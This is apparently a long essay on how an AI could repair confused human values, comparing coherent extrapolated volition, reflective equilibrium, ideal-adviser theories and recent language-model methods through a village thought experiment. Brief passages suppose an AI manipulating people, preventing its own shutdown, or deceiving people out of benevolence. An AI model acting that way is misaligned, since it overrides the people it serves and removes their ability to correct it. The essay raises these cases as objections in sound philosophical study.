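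Doing nothing is also a choice. A neglected shrine falls down, and coins left in a box don't heat a relative's home. When people have to act, they can settle the particular case and leave the principle open. A court that is unsure whether anyone has the kind of free will that justifies retribution still has to sentence the person it has convicted. It can shorten a prison sentence later, even though it can't give back the years already served, but it can't reverse an execution. Doubt about free will is therefore a much stronger reason to suspend executions than to release prisoners.

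At the other extreme, the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*. Once humanity was reasonably safe from catastrophe, it would spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what matters before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. Actual people would do the thinking, unlike in most of the idealized procedures that philosophers describe.

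A thousand years of reflection could lose far more value through the dangers of the period than through the delay itself. If civilization could last a billion years, and every year were worth the same, the delay would lose one millionth of the total value. Considering only that loss, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in a million. But if each century carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ruinous war or a permanent tyranny, ten centuries would carry a risk of about 1 percent, ten thousand times the loss from the delay. Reflection would still be worthwhile if it improved the odds by several percentage points, which is possible but far from certain.

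Someone would also have to stop impatient people from acting early, and whoever had that power could favor some conclusions over others. Dai adds that morality is partly a competition for status, so people might spend the centuries adopting values that impress their neighbors. Dai also worries that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, which would create new decisions faster than people could learn to make them. People would therefore need to slow technology during a long reflection as well.

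### Present and future selves

If an AI waits for people to decide, they will have changed by the time they do. Demski asks which version of them the AI should serve. It could always serve people as they currently are. It would then have nothing to gain by manipulating them, because it would judge each action by the values they held just before it. Its goals would shift whenever theirs did, but Demski thinks this may be the best available option, since nobody can be fully aligned with a person who isn't aligned with themselves.

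The same inconsistency can do much more damage when a capable AI acts on it. If the villagers favor shrines in spring and elder care in autumn, a village committee would probably still be debating the change when spring returned, whereas an efficient steward would already have demolished the shrines and rebuilt them.

Demski's alternative is an AI that stays loyal to people as they were when they switched it on. Its goals would be stable, but it might manipulate their later selves, or prevent them from shutting it down, if their earlier selves would have approved. After sixty years, it would be enforcing the wishes of dead villagers against the living.

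Serving people as they will be is no safer, because it gives the steward the same reason for wireheading. Even someone who asks an AI to serve another version of himself may misidentify that version. In one variation of Armstrong's story, the billionaire is growing senile and wants the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime, but he badly misremembers what he was like then. The valet could serve the billionaire as he is, as he was, or as he wrongly remembers himself.

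Present people have the strongest claim, since only they can object to what the steward is doing. They can use that claim to ask for time. When Demski's villager says she doesn't trust her first reaction to losing the ghosts, she is expressing a present wish, and a steward that serves her as she is now should respect it by holding off. She wants the judgment of a wiser later self. But she could become many different people, depending on whom she talks to and what happens to her first, and she hasn't said which of them she means.

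## What idealized reflection would do

The villager who distrusts her first reaction might instead trust the person she would become by learning more and thinking well. An *idealization procedure* specifies how to improve someone's knowledge and reasoning, and its output counts as what that person really values. The steward could use one to decide which of her possible later selves to listen to. The best-known procedures are coherent extrapolated volition, reflective equilibrium and ideal-adviser theories. They differ in who does the reflecting, what the reflection may change, and whether it uncovers values or creates them.

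### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligence whose builders could give it any goal they liked. In its opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. Extrapolating a volition means using a detailed model of a person's mind to work out what that person would choose under better conditions. The full proposal covers all of humanity and has eight clauses.

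The first four describe how people would improve. They would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might prefer a much simpler one after another week of thought. They would also be more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The murder is not part of his volition, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together", since they form their views by living and arguing with others.

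Fred's hope is a small case of value repair. In the example, Fred eventually realizes that celestial beings don't exist, but his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing. The extrapolation preserves that wish without the belief in celestial beings.

Two further clauses have the AI act only where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere. Where humanity's course depends on decisions nobody has made yet, the AI leaves the options open. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people can counter a weak, muddled one among 60 percent, so this isn't a majority vote. Under the last two clauses, the procedure should use only those of Fred's desires that he would want it to use, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

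### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he admits are ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability. A villager might have a 30 percent chance of coming to favor festivals, depending on whom she happened to talk to. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as in a man who would complain about the loss if the steward closed his shrine and about the waste if it kept the shrine open. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, and at a medium distance the answer would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

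Yudkowsky recommends that people extrapolate one another's wishes only a short way, because they do it badly and are too eager to interfere for other people's good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that. An AI may extrapolate further, but the further it goes, the less it should act on the result. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, because prevention needs less agreement than action.

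When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI must leave the question pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. It can't force people's wishes to agree, because the true answer may be that humanity doesn't want anything in particular. The designers may then try a very few other plausible definitions of "want", but after that they should accept failure. In a late revision of the essay, Yudkowsky moved the rules about how much agreement the AI needs out of the core proposal because he worried that they would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt.

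Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* distinguishes failure to agree on some questions from failure to agree on any. If people agree that they don't want to be destroyed but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from destruction and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If extrapolating their wishes produces no agreement even about survival, the designers have probably defined the extrapolation badly.

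In a village, the steward might extrapolate a hundred adults and find that 95 would want no old person to go cold, so it protects the forty coins for care. Most would regret selling the shrine land, so it refuses to sell. The widows strongly want to be free to remarry and nearly everyone else cares only mildly, so it drops the custom that prevents them. For the remaining sixty coins, 36 villagers would favor mourning places, 33 elder care and 31 festivals, and many would switch after a different conversation. The steward therefore settles the first three questions but has to leave the sixty coins to the living villagers, who most wanted help with that decision.

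Idealized reflection could also endorse deceiving the villagers, which they would hate to learn. As *Position* (2026) points out, an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception. The extrapolated villagers might well prefer that nobody tell an eighty-year-old man that his mother isn't listening. *Position* would rule this out by making honesty a fixed requirement that extrapolated preferences cannot override.

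Yudkowsky fixes only the starting point of the extrapolation, the minds of people now alive. Their beliefs, desires and characters can all change, but the extrapolation has to begin from standards they already have. We can ask what a person would mean by "wise" if they knew more, but asking what they would mean by it if they were wiser is circular, because we would already need to know what "wise" means.

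On Yudkowsky's view, the AI discovers where reflection would lead, but the people reflecting create some of what they arrive at. What Fred would choose under stated conditions is a matter of fact, and an AI could get it wrong. But Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality lies behind such choices, and expects people to find the answer "by making the decision". *Societal and technological progress* (2025) is therefore half right when it describes the proposal as a search for something "true and deep" that awaits discovery.

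### Reflective equilibrium

An older procedure asks real people to do the reflecting. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described it in the 1950s for rules of logic and inference. People change a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the stable result *reflective equilibrium*. Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes a process that comes down to these steps:

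1. People collect their first reactions to particular cases.
2. They discard reactions that they formed in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. Those that remain are their *considered judgments*.
3. They propose principles that would account for these judgments.
4. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one of them.
5. They bring in background theories, for example from psychology or economics, and use them to test both the principles and the judgments.
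6. They repeat this until everything fits, and start again when they learn something new.

Narrow equilibrium leaves out the fifth step. In Brophy's example of the fourth step, taken from Rawls, people reject the principle that whatever the majority wants is just, since they hold more firmly that no majority may take away a person's freedom of conscience. Daniels adds that the background theories in the fifth step need evidence largely independent of the moral judgments they test. Otherwise, people would merely be checking their prejudices against themselves.

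The villagers could reach a narrow equilibrium and still believe in their ghosts. They judge that honesty is right and that neglecting a shrine is wrong, and they explain both judgments by the principle that one should keep the ancestors content. The judgments and the principle agree, so the sixty coins still go to the shrines. The second step would catch the error only if it also excluded judgments that people made in ignorance of the facts, as Daniels's version does.

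In the wide version, the background theories include the steward's knowledge of ghosts and might include a history of what people did at the shrines. The old principle now has no object, so the villagers might try "do for those who raised you what they hoped you would do". This accounts for care of the old and for some memorials, but it also requires a daughter to marry the man her late father picked. The villagers are more confident that she may choose for herself than they are in the principle, so they limit it to hopes that don't govern the lives of the living. They might end up allocating 45 coins to elder care and 15 to places to mourn. A village that started by asking what neighbors owe one another might have held more festivals instead.

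Reflective equilibrium lets people revise any judgment, principle or theory to fit the others. On the usual reading, according to Brophy, reaching equilibrium justifies people's moral beliefs, which leaves open whether those beliefs describe anything independent of them. Rawls also gave the method the practical purpose of finding principles that members of a society could reliably agree to live by. This practical reading suits the shrines better because the villagers have no hidden answer to match, so agreeing on a principle is part of what makes it theirs.

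### Ideal advisers

*Ideal-adviser theories* also involve an improved version of a person, but their standard is what that version would want the actual person to do. In an example from Michael Smith, who set out his theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994), a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm and fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the actual man to leave the court, because he might lash out if he got close.

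In an example from the 1980s, Peter Railton describes a traveler called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want water. The idealization improves Lonnie's information and reasoning but keeps his constitution and circumstances fixed. Lonnie was dehydrated before anyone imagined Lonnie-Plus, so the verdict reveals something that was already true of him.

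Smith allows the adviser to change more. He counts making one's desires more coherent and unified as part of full rationality, so the adviser may gain some desires and lose others. Smith also defines a reason for action as what one's fully rational self would want one to do, so the adviser's wishes are the standard, not evidence of some further fact. He believes that all fully rational people would end up with the same wishes about any given situation. If they wouldn't, his account implies that there are no such reasons.

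This approach works rather well for the widow who talks to her husband at his grave. Her ideal adviser knows that he can't hear her and might feel no need to visit a grave, but could still want the widow to go every Sunday, knowing how lonely her afternoons would be otherwise. The common fund is harder, because a hundred villagers would have a hundred advisers. Railton's account of one person's good has no rule for combining their advice, and he treats morality separately, by asking what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. Smith needs the advisers to agree, and it's hard to see why they would all divide sixty coins the same way.

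### The believer who loses God

Each of these procedures has to deal with opinions that a person built on a mistake. Arbital's example is a lapsed believer who had held that goodness is whatever God commands. The believer could look for the nearest thing to God, return to the feelings that came before the theory, or go on lamenting God's absence. All three responses are stable, in that someone who had fully adopted one would not want to switch.

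Yudkowsky finds going back to the feelings most appealing because the theory depended on a factual error. Keeping the theory would take much more adjustment than keeping the feelings. From the standpoint of extrapolated volition, the reasoning that followed the error was also mistaken, and an AI need not preserve it.

People can go back to an earlier feeling only if their value came from one. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born trusting a Hive Queen they feel is all-knowing. If they began to doubt that she is, they would have no earlier feeling to go back to. They might decide that a queen who knows a great deal is good enough, or try to build one who knows more. Yudkowsky thinks they would most likely ask the Hive Queen what to do. Some of the villagers' devotion may be like the aliens' trust, since a man who misses his mother doesn't seem to have reasoned his way into speaking to her.

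Yudkowsky suggests asking what you would think if you had always known the truth and nobody had ever told you to be upset about it. A village child who grew up knowing that the dead can't hear would probably still visit her grandmother's grave. It is less clear whether she would believe that every family deserves a seat at the festival, if the only reason her elders ever gave was that the ancestors watch over all houses alike.

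### Which moral theories to keep

Yudkowsky leaves this last kind of question open, including the one about Alice's belief in private property. An AI could preserve people's moral theories unless that takes an enormous stretch, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or keep only intuitions and feelings.

Arbital argues for preserving theories because a good repair should leave most of a person's moral views unchanged, except where it corrects a clear error. People also won't feel helped by an AI that needlessly throws away a theory they cherish. The most powerful argument is that much of what people now value most, such as the belief that all thinking beings should have rights, isn't present in babies, and people may have reached it through factual mistakes. The Christian belief that God created all souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. An AI that undid every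 conclusion based on a false premise might undo the rejection of slavery.

The main opposing argument is that people are terrible at constructing moral theories. Yudkowsky suspects that most current theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose principles by how strongly they support a favored group. An extrapolation designed to respect all these theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell. This is a reason to check where a theory came from, and to start again from feelings if checking is hopeless. But an extrapolation from feelings alone might be selfish and rather angry, and might never recover most of altruism.

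The choice would make a large difference to the village. Suppose belief in ghosts produced two customs: every family, however poor, has a seat at the festival because the ancestors watch over all houses alike, and widows do not remarry because dead husbands are jealous. The villagers also believe in nursing their parents, which they learned by doing it and not from ghost stories.

| Rule the AI follows | A seat for every family | Ban on remarriage | A likely use of the sixty coins |
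|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve theories unless the stretch is enormous | Stays, as respect for every house | Stays, as respect for the dead | 20 for festivals, 20 for elder care, 20 for mourning places |
| Distrust theories from fragile reasoning | Goes | Goes | 40 for elder care, 20 for mourning places |
| Use intuitions only | Returns only if sympathy is strong enough | Returns only if jealousy is strong enough | Each family looks after its own dead and its own elders |

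The budgets are guesses, but the two customs show a weakness in the first two rules. Most people would want to keep the seats and free the widows from the ban. The rules can't produce that result, because both customs came from the same false belief and are equally easy to restate without it. To treat the customs differently, the AI would have to judge that equality is good and the ban is cruel, and neither rule gives it a way to make that judgment.

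Yudkowsky thinks people might be able to choose among the rules only by seeing which results made them recoil, perhaps by letting one person look. The article includes the objection that an ancient Greek might have recoiled from any future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle.

### Attempts with language models

In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to describe how language models could carry out parts of these procedures, mainly wide reflective equilibrium. Brophy argues that developers already follow something like it. They train a model on raw text, which supplies its first reactions, then filter those reactions using human ratings of its answers and organize the result with written principles. But they usually keep the principles fixed and adjust everything else to fit. Brophy therefore proposes a score for how well a model's moral verdicts, its written principles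 and a set of background ethical frameworks cohere. Software that detects contradictions between statements and classifiers trained on particular ethical theories would look for conflicts. If conflicts persisted, people would review the principles. Brophy has not built or tested any part of this proposal.

The steward could use such a score as an alarm, which de Blanc's translation rule lacks. It should detect a conflict between "keep the ancestors content" and a world without ancestors. But the conflict would disappear after any coherent repair, including one that dropped the value altogether, so the score wouldn't help much in choosing between repairs.

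Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, gives the model a more modest job. It would compare principles, think up counterexamples and point out inconsistencies in people's judgments, while people kept the authority to decide. Neuman warns that models may write polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains. The abstract refers to data comparing people's judgments of moral dilemmas with those of models, but the body of the draft mostly describes tests that researchers could run. One would describe the conditions of invented peoples and check whether a model's verdicts change when familiar group names replace the invented ones. Tennant et al. (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, caution that a computer that optimizes pursues an objective someone has already specified, whereas people seeking reflective equilibrium revise the principles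 themselves.

The most developed proposal is an optimization method all the same. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, start with a language model's answers to many questions. Their algorithm picks one question, draws a new answer in light of all the other answers, and repeats. The set gradually moves toward answers that predict one another well. Its *coherence* is the logarithm of their joint probability:

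log₂ [P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁) × P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) × …]

The researchers link this to reflective equilibrium and prove an accuracy guarantee that is strongest when the model's expectations are close to the process that generates the correct answers. In their preliminary experiments, measures of coherence tracked truthfulness better than a language model acting as judge did.

That is a real result for questions with correct answers, but the algorithm could go badly wrong for the shrines. Suppose a model has learned mostly from the village's songs. It gives "the ancestors mind neglect" a probability of 0.9 and, given that, "fund the shrines" 0.9, for a joint probability of 0.81 and a coherence of about −0.3. It gives "nobody minds" a probability of 0.1 and, given that, "fund elder care" 0.8, for a joint probability of 0.08 and a coherence of about −3.6. The algorithm would strongly favor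 the first pair. A model trained on a wider range of sources would correctly give "the ancestors mind neglect" a low probability, but it still couldn't approximate the correct answers about what the villagers should value next, because nobody has produced any.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested whether a model improves by practicing moral argument. Researchers rewarded the model for moral arguments that it scored itself. After this training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3 percent, and it gave far fewer hedged answers. But it still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often, at 7.5 percent instead of 5.2. The model became more decisive but not noticeably better at moral judgment, which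 is a poor sign for procedures that judge success by stability.

Other researchers keep the person in the process. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes dialogues in which a language model helps users work out how they want an AI agent to act. The premise is that people form preferences by reflecting in new situations instead of having them in advance. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want users to be able to authorize a system that helps them live up to their own higher goals, as long as it doesn't define those goals for them.

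Coherent extrapolated volition needs a simulated person who changes as the real one would, which is harder. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) proposes a test for the first step. Researchers would give people and simulated people the same balanced information and compare how far their opinions moved. A simulation may correctly report what a typical Republican thinks about immigration and still respond to new facts in a way no Republican would. The steward could run this test in the village by telling some families about the ghosts and comparing its forecasts with what they said a month later. It could not check in this way a forecast of what they would think after fifty years of growing up together.

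## Is idealization well defined when the starting concepts are confused?

Even a perfect forecast of the villagers' reflection would help only if the steward had chosen the right kind of reflection, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether there is a right kind. Most of their examples concern ordinary desires, such as those for marriage or ice cream. The difficulties they found get worse when the desire is about ghosts.

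### Why idealize at all

*Subjectivism* about a person's good is the view that things are good for her because she wants them. But people sometimes want things that turn out badly. As Sobel (2009) notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Most subjectivists therefore base a person's good on what she would want if she were better informed.

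In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles subjectivists to idealize desires. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is a better guide to it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and charging the battery would improve nothing. Subjectivists think that desires make things good, so they seem to have no reason to improve the desires first. They can reply that improved desires give more plausible results, but Enoch regards this as adjusting the theory to fit answers that people already believed on other grounds.

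Sobel replies by comparing idealization to a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, testers cleanse her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry for each one. They need no opinion about which flavor ought to win, since they only want her to taste each flavor as it really is. The woman wants to marry the sweetheart she imagines, who differs from the real one. Accurate information, like the testers' precautions, makes a desire more truly a desire for its object, and a subjectivist can value that without believing that facts about a person's good are independent of her desires. Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintained that the problem remains. But Sobel's reason for idealizing seems good enough for the sweetheart case and most everyday mistakes.

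According to Sobel, Enoch had already allowed that idealizers have a stronger position if they admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer their theory as a revision of it. That concession matters more for value repair, because anyone repairing a value about ghosts is revising from the start. The villagers needn't pretend that by "good" they always meant "what we would want after reflection". They could adopt that standard now, because it preserves much of how they already deliberate, but they would still have to specify which kind of reflection they meant.

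### Whether "fully informed" describes one point of view

The usual answer is reflection with full information. Sobel's reason for idealizing requires an accurate forecast of every option, including what living with it would feel like. In earlier articles, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel himself doubted that anyone could have such a forecast for every life open to her. In Sobel's example, someone who has sampled several of her possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

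*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of this dispute, reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of adviser. The first lives the possible lives in sequence and remembers earlier lives while living later ones, which spoils the comparison. The second forgets each life before starting the next. It experiences every life properly, but its judgments at different times may contradict one another, and then somebody has to combine them.

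Belief in ghosts is an even clearer case. To compare the lives open to a villager, the adviser would have to know what it is like to kneel at a shrine, completely confident that one's dead mother is listening. But the adviser is fully informed, so she knows that nobody is listening and can only remember or imagine that confidence.

Rosati took the point further in an article that Norlin (1995) reviewed, arguing that an adviser who could fully appreciate two very different lives would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but a life spent noticing how other people feel, or one spent stubbornly ignoring it, cultivates or stifles the feelings a person needs to appreciate that life. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, thinks that an argument of this kind succeeds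 against full-information theories as philosophers usually state them.

Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. In Norlin's illustration, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to. Sobel is less worried, because visitors to a town happily ask the locals which restaurants are good and don't find the resulting desires alien. That's true, but visitors ask people whose tastes they expect to share. Shemmer imagines an adviser who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The adviser would love his ordinary self to convert too, but his ordinary self could reasonably decline. In the village, the change might go the other way. An adviser who learned that there are no ghosts and lost all interest in the dead would want the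 villager to lose interest too, though the facts don't require that either.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. A theory could also require less, Norlin says, for example that a person know everything she is capable of knowing. Gwern objects that the argument assumes an adviser who never errs, and that any moral theory would fail that test because one can always invent a choice that depends on a mathematical question no method can answer. A reader adds that it isn't hard to rank a day spent with a good book above a day spent being beaten up by angry baboons.

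These replies are sensible, and they probably save idealization for choices like the one about the baboons. But they require an adviser to have only enough information, rather than all of it, so many different advisers would qualify, and they may disagree about the shrines.

### Choosing the procedure

Full information is again the most promising candidate for a procedure that is correct for everyone, whatever anyone thinks of it, but it may not settle how to weigh conflicting concerns. A person who has it has nothing left to learn about the world, so she won't make mistakes about means, such as pouring a glass of petrol in the belief that it is gin. But a villager who pities her aunt, who is cold, and can't bear to neglect her mother's shrine could know every fact about blankets and masonry and still not know how much each concern should count.

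The designers could also require calm, empathy and freedom from bias, but each requirement depends on a value judgment. The villager may best understand what her mother was to her while she is grieving, so it isn't clear why she should be calm when she decides. A bias is normally a tendency to miss the truth, and here there is no truth yet for her to miss. Borrowing standards from science doesn't help much either, because physicists like simple theories partly for their record of turning out to be right, and nobody has a similar record for simple values.

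It is also hard to say which changes of mind count as learning, and even a plausible test can misclassify them. The test is to distrust any influence that would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion, such as an orator who can talk a village into anything. This would count against the way children come to love their own village, since they would have come to love any other village the same way had they grown up there, yet no one calls that brainwashing. The test would also miss some dangerous influences, such as a sermon that persuades because of its particular message and would not work as well for the opposite one.

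Finally, a procedure that ignores people's attitudes needs some account of whose values it reveals. Suppose we asked what the village ox would want if it understood economics. There may be an answer, but the farmer would have no reason to take it as the ox's own wish. A villager is much closer to her informed self than the ox is to its own, but this is a difference of degree. It would shrink if the villager's informed self needed a mind that no human brain could hold.

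The designers could instead use whatever procedure the person endorses. This fits the spirit of subjectivism better, but people disagree about methods as much as they do about values. Some villagers trust argument, some prefer to sleep on it, some would ask the medium, and many would do all three. Telling them to use the best method wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which method is best.

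Even a villager with a clear view about methods has no obvious reason to put it above everything else she wants. Suppose she enjoys the thought of her cousin's shrine falling down and wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but probably because they think spite is ugly, not because wishes about our own desires always deserve priority. Putting her view about methods first also makes that view impossible to criticize. A man may believe in following the best argument wherever it leads, and then learn that it would lead him to abandon his mother's shrine. He can reasonably count that against the method.

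That suggests looking to the procedure the person would endorse after idealization, but we would still have to specify which idealization. If a procedure qualifies whenever she would endorse it after going through it, nearly any procedure will qualify. For example, a villager who spent ten years as the medium's apprentice would very likely recommend the apprenticeship afterwards.

Adding checks leads to a regress. A council of elders could review each step of the villager's reasoning, a second council could review the first, and nothing about the second council explains why there shouldn't be a third. People stop checking when they run out of time or patience, which is fine for making a decision. But if the outcome is supposed to define what is good for her, it matters that one more council might have reversed it. Combining her actual and idealized views would also require a reason for how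 much weight to give each.

### When the question loses its subject

These problems apply to any value, but a confused value has a further one. Suppose the steward asks someone, "What would you want for the ancestors' ghosts if you knew everything?" If she knew everything, she would know that there are no ghosts, and she wouldn't want anything for them.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred's question still has an answer once his mistake is corrected, because the diamond exists and is in the other box. The sweetheart exists too. Sobel's reason for idealizing was that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. Information can't improve the desire that the ancestors be content in this way, because there is no such condition to forecast.

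The steward could instead ask the informed villager what she would want done with the sixty coins, what she would want done for her mother's sake, or what she would want in place of the ancestors' company. She may well answer blankets to the first question, a shrine to the second and a festival to the third. This is worse than ordinary slanted wording, which people can at least compare with the question they meant to ask. Here, no informed person can still ask the original question, so the steward makes part of the repair when it chooses a replacement question.

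A defender of idealization has a good answer to this. The informed villager can leave the ghosts out and rank complete outcomes, such as a village with three shrines and a cold aunt or one with a single shrine and a warm aunt. These outcomes are all possible, and she could have an accurate idea of each, so the procedure does have options for her to rank.

But her ranking would depend on what she came to care about when she stopped believing in the ghosts, and that is what she wanted help deciding. Two informed versions of her could know the same facts and foresee the same outcomes, yet have reacted differently to losing the belief. One might feel released from her promises, and the other more bound by them.

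Idealization has less to start from when a concept is incoherent than when it merely refers to nothing. A villager can imagine a world with ghosts and say how she would treat them, which is some evidence of what she valued. If a will that is neither caused nor random is a contradiction, no possible world contains one, so she can't provide the same kind of evidence about it.

### When the instructions need repair too

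An idealization procedure also has to describe the improvements it makes, and people may understand those descriptions in terms of the mistake. Coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wish they were. A devout villager wishes to be someone her ancestors are proud of. The steward may ask what she would want if she were wiser, but in her village a wise woman may be one who hears the dead clearly. Making her wiser in that sense would mean making her better at hearing the dead. The steward therefore has to replace "wise" with another standard before the extrapolation starts, and she has not approved that standard on reflection.

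The terms philosophers use to define idealization can be confused too. Shemmer points out that an ideal adviser needs some standard for turning what she wants for herself into advice for someone who knows less. Using goodwill, the obvious standard, would be circular, because goodwill means wanting what is good for the other person, which is what the theory was meant to define. Shemmer suggests requiring instead that the advice respect the recipient's autonomy, at least in the sense that someone the recipient has good reason to trust could see the justification for it, but notes that philosophers disagree a great deal about what autonomy is. If the value being repaired is free will, the idea of autonomy may need repair too.

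The most general of these words is "should". In the Arbital article on rescuing the utility function, Yudkowsky says people should try to repair confused concepts instead of discarding them, and accepts that "should" is one of those concepts. The reasoning then goes in a loop. A person starts with a muddled sense that giving up on "better" and "worse" altogether would be a bad idea. Relying on that sense, she adopts a clearer account, under which she should do roughly what she would want to do if she knew all the facts. She then finds that giving up would have been a bad idea by the clearer standard too.

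Yudkowsky grants that this could be called circular but says it could equally be called self-consistent. People can only begin with the concepts they have. He also wants them to stay in touch with their original intuitions and abandon the new account if it turns out to have serious faults.

This is a fair defense against the charge that the whole project undermines itself, but it doesn't show which loop to enter, because self-approval is easy to get. A villager who starts out feeling that one should heed the medium can ask the medium, who will confirm it. Another starts out feeling that only living things deserve care, stops caring about the ancestors, and afterwards sees nothing missing. For Yudkowsky, the feelings a person starts with must determine which loop she enters. But those feelings may be closely balanced, and then the outcome depends heavily on what she hears first.

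### The same arguments in a different order

Suppose the villager has two commitments, "promises to the dead bind" and "a duty needs someone who can benefit", each with a weight of 5. While she believed in ghosts, the commitments never conflicted, because the dead could enjoy a promise kept. Now that she doesn't, they conflict, because she promised her mother a shrine and her mother can't benefit from one.

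She hasn't heard two arguments yet. The first, that nobody could take comfort in a deathbed promise if promises lapsed at death, adds 2 to the weight of promises. The second, that breaking this promise would hurt no one while the money would keep her aunt warm, adds 2 to the weight of benefit. After each argument, she compares the two commitments and permanently drops the weaker one.

| | Argument for promises comes first | Argument for benefit comes first |
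|---|---|---|
| At the start | Promises 5, benefit 5 | Promises 5, benefit 5 |
| After the first argument | Promises 7, benefit 5, so she drops benefit | Promises 5, benefit 7, so she drops promises |
| After the second argument | Nothing left for it to strengthen | Nothing left for it to strengthen |
| What she does with her money | Builds the shrine | Helps her aunt |

In both cases she has heard every argument and made no factual mistake. She would also approve of how she got there.

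With these numbers, the order decides the result only when the starting weights differ by less than 2, the strength of one argument. If promises had started at 8 and benefit at 5, promises would have won in either order. So the procedure gives a firm answer only to people who already clearly favored one side. For people who were evenly torn, who are the most likely to ask for it, the answer depends on which order they happened to use.

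One remedy is to keep every commitment until she has heard all the arguments. If promises had started at 6, they would then win 8 to 7 in either order, but from an even start she would finish with a 7 to 7 tie. A compromise is to drop a commitment only when it falls 4 behind. With two arguments of strength 2 on each side, there are six possible sequences of sides. The two in which both arguments for one side come first produce opposite winners, and the other four end in a tie. Waiting longer makes arbitrary answers rarer, but in an evenly balanced case it leaves her with no answer instead.

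The steward could also simulate both orders and split the money equally. That seems a decent way to treat two possible versions of one person, but neither version chose that rule of fairness. With more orders to simulate, the steward would also have to decide how much each counts.

Real people are less rigid than this model because they can revive old commitments. If the villager could do so, she would end at 7 against 7 whichever argument came first. However, the order of her experiences could still matter, because a winter spent nursing her aunt or carving her mother's name would change how she heard every later argument.

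### Evidence from philosophers and language models

The order in which moral cases are presented affects even professional philosophers' judgments. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same kinds of hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases concerned familiar puzzles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The order changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups'. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is close to what happens to the villager in the model.

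Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to reduce the effect in a second study, published in 2015. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't help. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issues were no less susceptible, nor were those who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

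A questionnaire takes minutes, so these studies don't show that order would still matter after years of thought. A philosopher who had a decade to compare the cases might well overcome the effect of reading one before another. But the studies do show that training and a pause for thought aren't enough to remove that effect. Such a pause is the only part of idealization that anyone can easily test, because nobody can repeat decades of reflection with the arguments in a different order.

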